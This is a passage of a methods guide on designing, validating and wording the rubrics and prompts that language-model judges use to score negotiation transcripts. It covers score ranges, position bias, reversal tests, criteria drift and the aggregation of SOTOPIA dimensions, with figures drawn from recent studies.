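| The candidate answers the manager's direct questions | 0.6 | Fail |
| The candidate never withdraws an offer that the manager has accepted | 0.4 | Pass |

The candidate's score is 1.4 out of 2.0, or 70%.

The same formula works for graded dimensions if each grade is first converted to a number between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues grade from 0 to 2 and divide by 2. Bai and colleagues start at 1 and divide by the highest level, so with five levels the lowest possible score is 20 out of 100. In their example, grades of 3, 2, 3 and 3 with weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25 produce a score of 56. If the lowest grade counted as zero, the same grades would produce 45, so readers need the formula as well as the score.

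Evidence on which form judges apply most accurately is mixed, and none of it comes from negotiations. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, with human graders. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two graders rank everything in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. On a task about following instructions, the results were:

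| Form | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Yes/no items, each in its own call | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Yes/no items, all in one call | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Judges that answered all the items at once leaned heavily towards "yes". On essays, GPT-4o mostly agreed with people more on separate dimensions than on the overall score when the overall rubric was complicated, but not on the two tasks with simpler rubrics. Adding three example essays and more context helped GPT-4o on every dimension.

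Newer judges may be better at scoring a whole rubric at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judging all criteria together with judging them one at a time, and finds a clear difference in accuracy in only four combinations of judge and dataset. A researcher with seven dimensions could therefore try one call per transcript on a sample before paying for seven calls per transcript on the full set.

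Partial credit seems to lower judges' agreement with people. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of long research reports, agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 on a scale up to 1 when each item was either met or unmet, and 0.53 to 0.57 when a middle grade was available. Some of that drop is expected, since three options leave more room for disagreement than two. But *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that judges are stricter than experts about whether an answer satisfies an item, and suggests that judges and experts treat partly satisfied items differently. An item such as "the candidate was open about its priorities" is prone to this problem, because a candidate can be open about one priority and silent about another.

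Splitting a rubric into a checklist doesn't guarantee better scores. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) found that using checklists selectively tended to help judges choose between two answers, but helped less consistently when they scored one answer directly. Asgari and colleagues presented the same six checks as a list, a paragraph and separate 1-to-5 scores, and the judge passed 96%, 98% and 96% of the correct reports, respectively.

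One large exception was a dataset of answers based on source documents, where the judge passed 41% of the faithful answers when ten checks formed a list and 75% when the same checks formed a paragraph. With the list, one failed check was enough to fail an answer, while with the paragraph the judge could pass an otherwise good answer despite a borderline point.

Requiring a transcript to pass every item makes the rubric stricter with each item added. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good transcripts, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good transcripts pass. A weighted sum is less strict, but it lets a high score for courtesy offset a lie. A researcher who considers lying disqualifying can report it separately.

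A judge's answers to individual checklist items are often wrong even when the overall result is sound. Wang and colleagues tested 11 judge setups on 402 yes/no items labelled by experts, and the setups were right 76% to 84% of the time. The experts had initially disagreed on 65 of the items. Yet the benchmark's ranking of research assistants closely matched a human ranking (correlation 0.89). Many errors evidently cancel out across thousands of items, but they won't in a study that relies on one item, such as whether a candidate lied about its rival offer.

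Judges also do better on some criteria than others. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading student work, tested replacing one of the human raters with the best available model. Agreement within the group held up on 91 of 103 criteria. The paper also cites earlier work in which models agreed with people more on factual criteria and did worse on overall scores, and it advises checking every criterion separately. For negotiations, yes/no items suit events that either occur in the transcript or don't, and graded dimensions suit matters of degree, such as courtesy. A study that needs one overall score can calculate it from these separate scores and publish them too.

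### Revising the rubric

Researchers seldom get the wording right before they have read some transcripts. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine practitioners who wrote criteria for a language model's output and then graded it. The model's task was to pick out well-known people and things from tweets. Five practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more results they wanted to require only that most were. One participant twice marked down outputs that seemed fine, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

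The paper calls this criteria drift and suggests that more time probably would not have prevented it, because people adapt their criteria to whatever they are grading. In a negotiation study, drift is harmless during a pilot but damaging during the main run, when a 3 on the first hundred transcripts might not mean the same as a 3 on the last hundred. One participant suggested that everyone look at 20 or more examples before writing criteria, which seems a reasonable minimum for a pilot.

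Trace2Eval (November 2026) offers a current protocol for the next stage. Its authors apply it to software, but the steps carry over to transcripts:

1. Two people score the same sample independently and write down a reason for each score.
2. The team compares the scores and reasons, rewrites the anchors that caused disagreement, and has both people score again. It repeats this until they agree well.
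3. A third person looks at both sets of scores and reasons, examines the work directly, and sets a reference score.
4. The judge scores the sample with the human rubric. Where it departs from the reference, the team revises the judge's detailed instructions and leaves the dimensions, weights and reference scores alone.

The restriction in step 4 matters because a team could otherwise raise agreement by moving the human scores towards the judge's.

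On 56 pieces of software, Shi and colleagues still found low agreement after correcting for chance, averaging 0.34 between the two people and 0.14 between the judge and each person. Such figures can be low even when graders mostly agree, if nearly everything gets the same grade, and the paper also reports that 97.5% of the judge's grades were within one point of the reference. But the scale runs from 0 to 2, so a judge that always answered 1 would have been within one point 100% of the time.

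A language model can suggest changes to the rubric's wording, provided that the team tests each change against human scores. When Asgari and colleagues had a model improve their hand-written checks without human scores, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%, because the model added requirements of its own. Across all their experiments, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only 2 had ever failed a correct piece of work. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) also finds that clarifying a rubric without human labels can make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people.

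The sample needs both good and bad examples. One of Asgari and colleagues' rubrics gave almost every report a failing grade. It would be 89% accurate on a sample in which 90% of the reports were flawed, but only 52% accurate if half were. A team testing a rubric for honesty should therefore include plenty of honest negotiators and report separately how many of them the judge wrongly marks as dishonest. It should also hold back some transcripts for a final check, because rubric wording that works on the pilot sample may not work on new transcripts.

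After that check, the team freezes the rubric's text. Transluce's software numbers the versions of a rubric and stores the version with each result, so a reader can tell which wording produced a score. If a serious fault appears during the main run, the team has to fix it and rescore every transcript.

### Rewriting "start date flexibility"

Zhou and colleagues' description of this metric, "assess how well the agent negotiated their preferred start date", doesn't match the metric's name. The description also doesn't make clear how to score the following two hiring negotiations.

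In transcript A, the candidate asks for $120,000 and June 1, and the manager offers $105,000 and August 1. The candidate replies, "June 1 is the only date I'll take." The manager accepts June 1, and they settle on $110,000.

Transcript B opens with the same two offers. This time the candidate says, "I could start on June 15 or July 1 if you can reach $115,000." The manager chooses July 1 and agrees to the salary.

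A judge that follows the description could give candidate A a 5 for getting its preferred date, while one that goes by the name could give it a 1 for refusing to move. Candidate B could get a 3 for ending up halfway between the two sides' preferred dates. It could also get a 5, either for being flexible or for using the date to win a higher salary. (B's deal is in fact worth more to the candidate, at 5,700 points against 5,400.)

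The rewritten rubric settles on one meaning, willingness to move:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | How readily the candidate proposes or accepts a start date other than June 1, the date worth most to it. |
| What counts | Any other date that the candidate proposes or accepts, alone or together with a salary. Asking for something in return does not lower the score. |
| What does not count | How far the date moves, how many points the deal earns, and how polite the candidate is. |
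| Evidence | The public messages and the final terms. |
| Score 1 | The candidate never proposes or accepts another date and never says that it would consider one. |
| Score 2 | The candidate says that it would consider another date but never proposes or accepts one. |
| Score 3 | The candidate accepts another date from the manager but proposes none itself. |
| Score 4 | The candidate proposes exactly one other date. |
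| Score 5 | The candidate proposes two or more other dates, together or in turn, or a range of dates. |
| Missing evidence | If neither party ever proposes a date other than June 1, give 0 for "not tested". |
| Output | The score, the round and exact words that support it, and one sentence of explanation. |

Candidate A now gets a 1 and candidate B a 5. In SOTOPIA-S4, researchers would enter a range of 0 to 5 and remove the zeros before averaging. They should also report the candidate's points with the score, because a candidate that offers August 1 and July 15 without asking for anything also gets a 5, and may have given away money.

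A pilot would probably still reveal gaps. If a candidate says "early summer" would suit it, one scorer might call that a range and give a 5, while another might call it general willingness and give a 2. The team could then add to the anchor for 5 that a range counts only if the candidate names its first and last dates.

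## Choosing the score range

The rewritten start-date rubric numbers its five descriptions from 1 to 5. A researcher could number the same descriptions 0 to 4, −2 to 2, or 5 down to 1. The numbering affects the results because judges do more than match transcripts to descriptions. It also matters when someone averages the score with other scores.

The main choice is the number of steps. Each step should mark a difference that a reader can find in the transcript. A yes/no score can't separate a candidate who accepts July 1 from one who proposes three other dates. A range of 0 to 100 asks the judge to tell a 63 from a 64, and nobody can write anchors for that. Extra steps also make exact agreement rarer, so a judge looks less consistent on ten steps than on five even if its opinions are equally steady. (The number of options may also affect position bias, a judge's habit of favouring options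 by their place in a list, which is a matter for the prompt.)

If a rubric allows fractional scores, a judge that can't decide between the anchors for 3 and 4 can give a 3.5. But no anchor describes a 3.5, so two judges can give it for different reasons. SOTOPIA requires its judge to answer in whole numbers.

Negative scores suit qualities that have a neutral point, such as a negotiation's effect on a relationship. Courtesy has no neutral point, so a judge asked to score it from −5 to 5 would have to invent one.

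Finally, the researcher has to decide whether a high score is good. People usually expect it to be, but they also expect a high score to mean more of the quality the dimension is named after. These expectations conflict for a dimension called "deception", and the easiest fix is to rename it "honesty".

### 0 to 5, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the score range changes how well language-model judges agree with people. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items, drawn equally from six benchmarks, on ranges of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used the ranges in random order, with about a week or more between sessions on the same material to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores. The models ranged from GPT-4o to the much smaller Mistral 7B. Both students and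 models could give fractional scores.

For each item, the researchers averaged the 12 human scores and the six model scores separately. They then compared the two sets of averages using the absolute-agreement form of the ICC and measured the average gap between them.

| Range | Human–judge ICC | Average gap, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
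| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The shortest range did best and the middle one worst. But these figures come from a panel of six judges, and most negotiation studies use a single judge. On the 0-to-5 range, GPT-4o reached 0.816 as the only judge and Mistral reached 0.596, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of range.

The order of the ranges also changed from one benchmark to another:

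| Task | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity of a text (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral decisions (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Quality of a summary (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness of an answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Quality of a chat answer (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

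For sentence similarity the longest range came first, and for chat answers the 0-to-10 range did, although it was the weakest overall.

These small differences may be only sampling error. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals in their tables, but a rough calculation for 150 items puts the 95% interval around 0.853 at about 0.80 to 0.89, which contains all three overall results. Because the raters scored the same items on every range, a paired test could detect smaller differences than that interval suggests. Still, a gap of 0.013 is too small to justify choosing 0 to 5 over 0 to 100. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, and the interval around the 0.570 for chat answers runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so that exception may well be chance.

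All six models agreed with people less on a 0-to-10 range than on a 0-to-5 range. The same happened all eight times when the researchers reran Llama and Gemini at four temperatures each. This is weaker evidence against 0 to 10 than it first appears, because every comparison uses the same human scores. If the students happened to score less carefully on the 0-to-10 range, every model would seem to judge worse on it.

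Some of the weakness of the 0-to-10 range may come from a few people in one round of scoring. Agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on 0 to 5 to 0.836 on 0 to 10, while agreement among the six female students barely changed (0.933 and 0.932). The judges' agreement with the male students also fell more than their agreement with the female students. The judges agreed with one another slightly better on 0 to 10 than on either other range.

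The result is also hard to apply to the hiring scenario for other reasons. None of the six tasks was a negotiation. The prompts for most tasks listed factors to consider but didn't describe what each score meant, whereas the start-date rubric has an anchor for every score. Because raters could use fractions, the researchers compared ranges without controlling how many different scores were available. A judge that can give 3.7 out of 5 has about as many options as one that can give 37 out of 50. The researchers didn't test whole-number scores, which SOTOPIA's judge produces.

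In the same data, the judges' reliability varied more with the task than with the score range, which should worry negotiation researchers more. On the 0-to-5 range, the reliability of the judges' panel was 0.969 for sentence similarity and 0.963 for toxicity, but only 0.632 for chat answers and 0.573 for summaries. The human panel's reliability was 0.899 for chat answers and 0.930 for summaries. An average over 12 people is steadier than one over six judges, but correcting for that would still leave the human panel at about 0.87 on summaries. Pooling all 150 items hides this difference between tasks, because the judges' overall reliability is 0.944. Courtesy and reciprocity seem closer to the quality of a summary than to the similarity of two sentences, so researchers should expect judges to disagree about them on any range.

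### Turning the scale upside down

Li and colleagues also compared each judge's own scores across the three ranges, using the complete benchmarks. After they converted all scores to a common scale, the average ICC was 0.949 for toxicity and 0.740 for chat answers. Mistral's ICC for chat answers was only 0.479. But the judges ran at a temperature of 1, so their scores would have varied somewhat even if the range had stayed the same, and this comparison doesn't show by how much.

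Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, measured that ordinary disagreement and subtracted it. They kept the descriptions in a rubric and reversed the numbers, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". The test has four steps:

1. The judge scores every item with the normal rubric.
2. It scores them again with the same rubric. The share of identical scores is its repeat agreement.
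3. It scores them with the reversed rubric. On a five-point scale, the researchers convert each reversed score *s* back with 6 − *s*, then count how many match the first run. This share is the reversal agreement.
4. They subtract the reversal agreement from the repeat agreement.

Suppose a judge gives candidate B a 5 for start date flexibility. With the numbers reversed, it should give a 1, which converts back to 5. If it gives a 2, which converts to 4, either the numbering has influenced the judge or its scores vary from run to run. One case can't show which, but the subtraction over many items gives an estimate of the numbering's effect.

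Kim and colleagues ran seven judges on five benchmarks, all at a temperature of 0. In 30 of the 35 combinations, agreement dropped by more than their tolerance of two percentage points. In 25 of those, the confidence interval for the drop was entirely above zero. Larger models didn't always have smaller drops. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had a bigger drop than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks.

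Two judges show why the subtraction is needed. On summaries, their results were:

| Judge | Repeat agreement | Reversal agreement | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | about 17 points |
| gpt-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | about 4 points |

Gemma and gpt-5.4 look equally robust if we compare only their reversal agreement. But Gemma almost always repeats its scores when the rubric stays the same, so nearly all its disagreement appears only when the numbers change. Most of gpt-5.4's disagreement occurs even when the rubric is unchanged. A researcher who picked Gemma for its near-perfect repeatability would therefore get a judge that is much more sensitive to numbering than gpt-5.4.

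The kind of criterion seems to matter too. For six of the seven judges, the smallest drop on summaries was for factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source text. The drop was larger for coherence and relevance, which call for an overall impression. Kim and colleagues suggest that an external reference steadies the judge, but they treat this as a hypothesis because gpt-5.4 showed the opposite pattern and safety was badly affected despite fairly explicit criteria. If they are right, a dimension scored from quoted start dates should be less affected than "fairness of the process", though this is a guess because the study did not include negotiations.

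The proposed remedy is to score each item in both directions and average the normal score with the converted one. A candidate that scores 5 on the normal rubric and 4 after conversion gets 4.5. This raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations compared with a single normal run, but the gains were small, at most 0.04 on Kendall's tau.

Averaging any two runs removes some noise, though, so a fairer comparison is with two runs in the same direction. The appendix reports that comparison for four judges on five benchmarks. The mixed average did not clearly beat both the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs in any of the 20 combinations. When Gemma judged general chat answers, the mixed average was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two normal runs, but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed runs. Most of the gain over normal runs therefore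 came from the reversed scale working better on that benchmark. On summaries, Gemma did slightly better with the normal scale.

Scoring in both directions is therefore useful when a researcher can't tell which direction suits the judge, but it doubles the cost. For a hiring study, running the four-step test on the pilot transcripts first would be cheaper. If reversing the numbers lowers agreement by only a point or two, one direction is enough. If it lowers agreement by 17 points, the researcher could try another judge, or score in both directions and check the average against human scores.

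### Adding scores together

Ranges also matter when researchers combine several dimensions. Suppose one candidate gets 9 out of 10 for goal completion and 2 on the 1-to-5 start-date scale, and another gets 6 and 4. The raw averages are 5.5 and 5.0, so the first candidate wins, largely because goal completion has a longer range. The usual correction puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (*s* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

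Here *s* is the score, and *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest scores allowed. The first candidate now has 0.90 and 0.25, and the second has 0.60 and 0.75. Their averages are 0.58 and 0.68, so the second candidate wins.

SOTOPIA's seven dimensions don't have that problem, because every range is ten points wide. But they start in different places. Zhou and colleagues published the mean scores of four models, as judged by GPT-4. These are the figures for the strongest model and the weakest, MPT-30b-chat:

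| Dimension | Range | GPT-4 | MPT | GPT-4, rescaled | MPT, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 7.62 | 4.10 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9.28 | 6.17 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | 3.73 | 2.11 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 1.94 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Financial benefits | −5 to 5 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
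| Secret | −10 to 0 | −0.14 | −0.07 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average | | 3.31 | 1.87 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The raw and rescaled averages both give a one-point change the same weight in every dimension, so they always rank agents in the same order. Rescaling moves the zero and divides by ten, which changes the percentage gap between agents. GPT-4's raw average is 77% higher than MPT's, and its rescaled average is 23% higher. An agent that scored 0 on all seven dimensions would have a raw average of 0 and a rescaled average of 0.43, partly because breaking no rules and leaking no secrets earns full marks on two dimensions.

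Percentage gains are therefore risky on these scales. *ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a method for switching an agent's strategy during a conversation, uses the rescaled average as a training signal but reports its results on the raw scales. It raises the relationship score on SOTOPIA's hardest scenarios from 1.32 to 2.43, which the paper calls a gain of 83.79%. After rescaling, the same change is from 0.63 to 0.74, or about 18%. The larger figure is defensible, since 0 on this dimension means that the relationship didn't change. The overall average has no such meaningful zero, so it is safer to report gains in points and give the range, as in "a gain of 1.11 points on a scale from −5 to 5".

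Equal weights don't give the dimensions equal influence on a comparison, because a dimension can only separate two agents if their scores on it differ. Goal completion and believability account for about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and MPT, while secret and social rules account for practically none. Dividing each score by how much it typically varies, instead of by its range, would even out the influence, but it would also magnify the difference of 0.07 on the secret dimension, which could easily be noise. A researcher who cares most about the deal and honesty in a hiring study should choose weights that reflect this and publish them.

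### Two versions of the financial range

Anyone comparing overall SOTOPIA scores across papers should first check which range each paper uses for the financial score. *ALSO*, by Li and colleagues, uses the original −5 to 5, while *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* uses 0 to 10.

The overall range that a paper quotes can show which financial range it uses. The overall range is −30/7 to 40/7 with the original ranges and −25/7 to 45/7 with a financial range of 0 to 10. A paper that quotes −25/7 to 45/7 must therefore be using the 0 to 10 financial range, even if it cites the original for its dimensions.

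If an agent that neither gains nor loses money gets a 0 on one range and a 5 on the other, its overall score differs by 5/7, or about 0.71, which is a large difference for this benchmark. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) also reports the plain mean of seven dimensions, which ranges only from 3.07 to 3.96 on the full set of SOTOPIA scenarios across all the models and training methods in its main table.

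The discrepancy may just be an error in the write-up. *Adaptive Social Learning* reports an average overall score of 3.62 for two copies of DeepSeek-V3 talking to each other, and *ALSO* reports the same average for two copies of DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4o was the judge in both. If it had scored "no gain" five points higher in one set of experiments than in the other, the averages would probably have differed by about 0.7. But the model versions differ, and a judge might score "no gain" as 0 on either range, so the matching averages are not conclusive.

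A study's code can show which score range it used. A researcher should check the range stated in the judge's prompt and the limits the program enforces, then search the saved financial scores for negative values. A single −2 rules out a range of 0 to 10. If no scores are negative, the range may have made losses impossible to record. That would be a serious problem in a negotiation study, where an agent can accept a deal worse than its BATNA.

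### Ranges that nobody uses

SOTOPIA scores the secret and social rules dimensions in whole numbers from −10 to 0, but the four models' means all lie between −0.14 and −0.07. Nearly every episode must have received the top score of 0. This clustering at the top of a range is called a ceiling effect, and it prevents the measure from distinguishing between the agents there.

The mean also hides how frequent and how severe the violations were. A mean of −0.10 could come from a minor violation (−1) in one episode in ten or a severe one (−10) in one episode in a hundred. Those are very different risks for a company that wants to send an agent into salary talks. The same ambiguity applies to the mean of −0.60 on social rules for people who negotiated with GPT-4 on the hardest scenarios.

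Scores may hit the ceiling because the agents really behave well, because the scenario gives them nothing to leak, or because the judge misses violations. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 often scored these two dimensions higher than people did. A researcher can test the judge by planting violations, for example by editing a few transcripts from the hiring scenario so that the candidate tells the manager how many points each salary is worth to it. If the judge still gives those transcripts a 0, it is missing violations.

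Bunched scores also make agreement harder to measure. In the grading-scale study by Li and colleagues, judges and people were closest together on chat answers, with an average gap of only 8.5% of the 0-to-5 range. Yet chat answers had the lowest ICC on that range, at 0.517. When items hardly differ, even small disagreements lower the ICC a lot. (The formula belongs with the tests of repeatability.)

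For rare events, a count is usually more informative than a long scale. The researcher could report the share of episodes in which the candidate revealed any private points, then grade severity only in those episodes. Readers can tell what happened from "2 leaks in 200 episodes, both serious", but not from a mean of −0.08.

Believability scores may soon have the same problem. GPT-4 already averaged 9.28 out of 10 in 2023, which leaves little room for newer models to score higher. Adding higher scores to the range would help only if their anchors described better behaviour that agents sometimes fail to show.

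### A range for the start-date rubric

The start-date rubric should keep its whole-number scores from 1 to 5, with 5 for the candidate most willing to move on the date, because it describes five kinds of behaviour that a reader can tell apart. A sixth score would need a sixth description, and a fractional score would not match any description. The good result for a 0 to 5 scale in the grading-scale study lends little support to this choice, since those raters could use fractions and mostly worked without anchors.

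Willingness to move has no neutral point, so the range doesn't need negative scores. A high score should mean more flexibility, to match its name. It doesn't have to mean a better negotiator, which is another reason not to average this score with the candidate's points.

The rubric also uses 0 for "not tested", but a judge could easily read 0 as one step worse than 1 and give it to the most stubborn candidates. During the pilot, the researcher should check every 0 against the dates that the parties proposed. The lowest real score is still 1, so rescaling to a 0–1 range requires (*s* − 1)/4. A program that takes the limits 0 and 5 from the software would use *s*/5 and give a score of 0.2 instead of 0 to a candidate who refused to move.

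The pilot should also show how often the judge uses each score. Language models may well offer several dates habitually, and if nine candidates in ten get a 5, the rubric will barely distinguish between them. The researcher would then have to rewrite the top anchors, for example by reserving the 5 for candidates who propose a date in the manager's preferred half of the summer.

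## Wording and ordering the judge's prompt

Once the start-date rubric has its text and range, the researcher has to turn it into a prompt. The anchors can run from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1, start date flexibility can come before or after reciprocity, and the instructions can tell the judge to "rate" or "assess" the candidate. Each of these choices can change the scores, even though none of them changes what the rubric means.

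### The order of the score options

A judge that picks one of five anchors is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, so position bias can affect its score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in six open-weight judges (models anyone can download and run). The judges scored chat answers, stories and summaries from four datasets. Each description kept its number and only its place in the list changed, unlike in the reversal test.

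Each judge scored every item under ten different orders. Five of them rotate the list (1-2-3-4-5, then 2-3-4-5-1, and so on), and the other five rotate it backwards. Every score appears exactly twice in each place, so a judge that goes only by the content will pick each place 20% of the time, however many 4s it gives. On summaries, the judges did this instead:

| Judge | Picked the first option | Picked the last option |
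|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B tends to choose the first option, and Gemma-3-27B has a strong tendency to choose the last. If the start-date anchors are listed from 1 to 5, Gemma would probably rate candidates as more flexible than they were, and GPT-OSS-20B would probably rate them as less flexible.

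The order also affects rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the four answers to each prompt twice, once by average score over the ten orders and once by average score over ten readings in the usual order. The top-ranked answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Position bias can't explain all of this, because GPT-OSS-120B has almost none and its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Ties may explain some of it. At a temperature of 0, a judge gives nearly the same whole number each time it reads the same order, so several answers will often share the top score. Averaging over different orders separates them.

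Averaging over the ten orders brought scores closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Three orders gave roughly two thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%. Running the judge ten times with a single order gave only 8% of the gain, but repeated runs hardly differ at a temperature of 0, so averaging them could remove little noise.

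Position bias also varies with the number of options. Xu and colleagues measured it with Cramér's V, which is 0 when a judge picks each position equally often and 1 when it always picks the same position.

| Options | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.168 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.066 |
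| 5 | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.069 | 0.114 |
| 9 | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.158 | 0.220 |

Five of the six judges were least biased with three or five options, which mildly supports using five anchors in the start-date rubric. The table overstates the rise in bias from five options to nine, because the nine-option figures cover only stories and summaries, where the bias tends to be stronger. On those two datasets alone, Gemma-3-27B's figure for five options is about 0.15, so its bias grows by about half rather than doubling.

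Most attempts to reduce the bias by changing the prompt failed. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, and asking it to check the response step by step reduced the bias by only 8%. Writing the anchors as a paragraph increased it by 21%. Changing the temperature had no effect, and more reasoning effort had no consistent effect. Adding a worked example at each end of the scale worked best, reducing the bias by a third. For the start-date rubric, transcripts A and B could serve as the examples for 1 and 5, as long as the researcher leaves them out of any test of the judge.

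### The order of the dimensions

When one prompt asks for several scores, the order of the dimensions also matters. Xu and colleagues rotated the six dimensions of a story rubric and the four of a summary rubric. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and dimension, the score depended significantly on the dimension's position. The average gap between a dimension's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's "engagement" scores for stories were about half a point above their average when that dimension came first and a quarter of a point below when it came fourth.

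The prompt in that experiment asked for scores without explanations, much like *PieArena*'s reputation prompt, which always starts with integrity and ends with conduct. A fixed order probably shifts all agents' scores in roughly the same way, so it is fairly safe for comparing two agents' integrity. It is riskier for comparing dimensions, because the order could itself make agents seem more honest than collaborative.

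Scoring each dimension in a separate call removes the problem, and the cost rises much less than the number of calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September 2026. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because a judge has to write an answer for every dimension either way.

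Neither method was consistently more accurate in that study. Of the four clear differences in accuracy, two favoured scoring the whole rubric at once, by about six points each on learners' essays, and two favoured separate calls, by 5.3 and 4.5 points on answers to questions.

Negotiation transcripts are long, so separate calls could cost relatively more than they did in that study. Providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the same opening. But each request in the study gave the criterion before the text, so Luna paid full price for nearly every text each time. Putting the transcript first and the dimension last should avoid this, though a researcher would need to check that the new layout doesn't change the scores.

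### Labels and example answers

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed one part of the judge's prompt at a time. The baseline listed the scores from 1 to 5 and gave no example answer. The researchers then reversed or shuffled the list, replaced the numerals with letter grades or Roman numerals, or added an example answer that deserved a 5. All the judges ran at a temperature of 0. On BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 model responses with human scores, these changes altered the following shares of scores:

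| Change | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 24.2% | 28.6% | 46.2% | 31.0% |
| Listed in random order | 22.6% | 30.9% | 26.1% | 34.9% | 28.0% |
| Letters E to A | 18.2% | 19.9% | 25.1% | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 19.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Example answer worth 5 | 45.5% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 35.4% |

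These figures include the disagreement the judges would have shown with nothing changed. That disagreement could make up much of the smaller figures, since about 14% of gpt-5.4's summary scores in the reversal study changed on a simple rerun. Most of the altered scores also moved by only one point.

Changing the format altered scores but usually didn't make them worse. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.567 at baseline, 0.584 with the list reversed, 0.563 with letters and 0.575 with Roman numerals. Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as a descending list or letter grades, but the evidence is weak. Reversing the list raised Mistral's correlation from 0.507 to 0.538 on BiGGen Bench and left it almost unchanged on the other dataset with human scores. A researcher without pilot results that favour letters may as well keep Arabic numerals, which need no conversion.

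Example answers had a larger and more consistent effect. Li and colleagues began their study after noticing that a single 4-point example, added to a prompt for judging a financial assistant, shifted the scores of unrelated responses. In their experiments, an example scored from 1 to 4 pulled several judges towards its own score. An example scored 5 didn't have this drawback and gave some of the highest correlations with human scores, so many of the changes it caused were probably improvements.

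That advice works better for questions with a single best answer than for negotiations. A candidate can earn a 5 for start date flexibility by offering two dates at once, offering them in turn or naming a range. A judge shown an example of only one of these might mark down the others. The example would also include a particular salary and tone, which should not affect this score. Short excerpts that contain only the relevant offers are therefore safer than a full example negotiation, and two excerpts, one from each end of the scale, are probably safer than one.

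### Rewording the instructions

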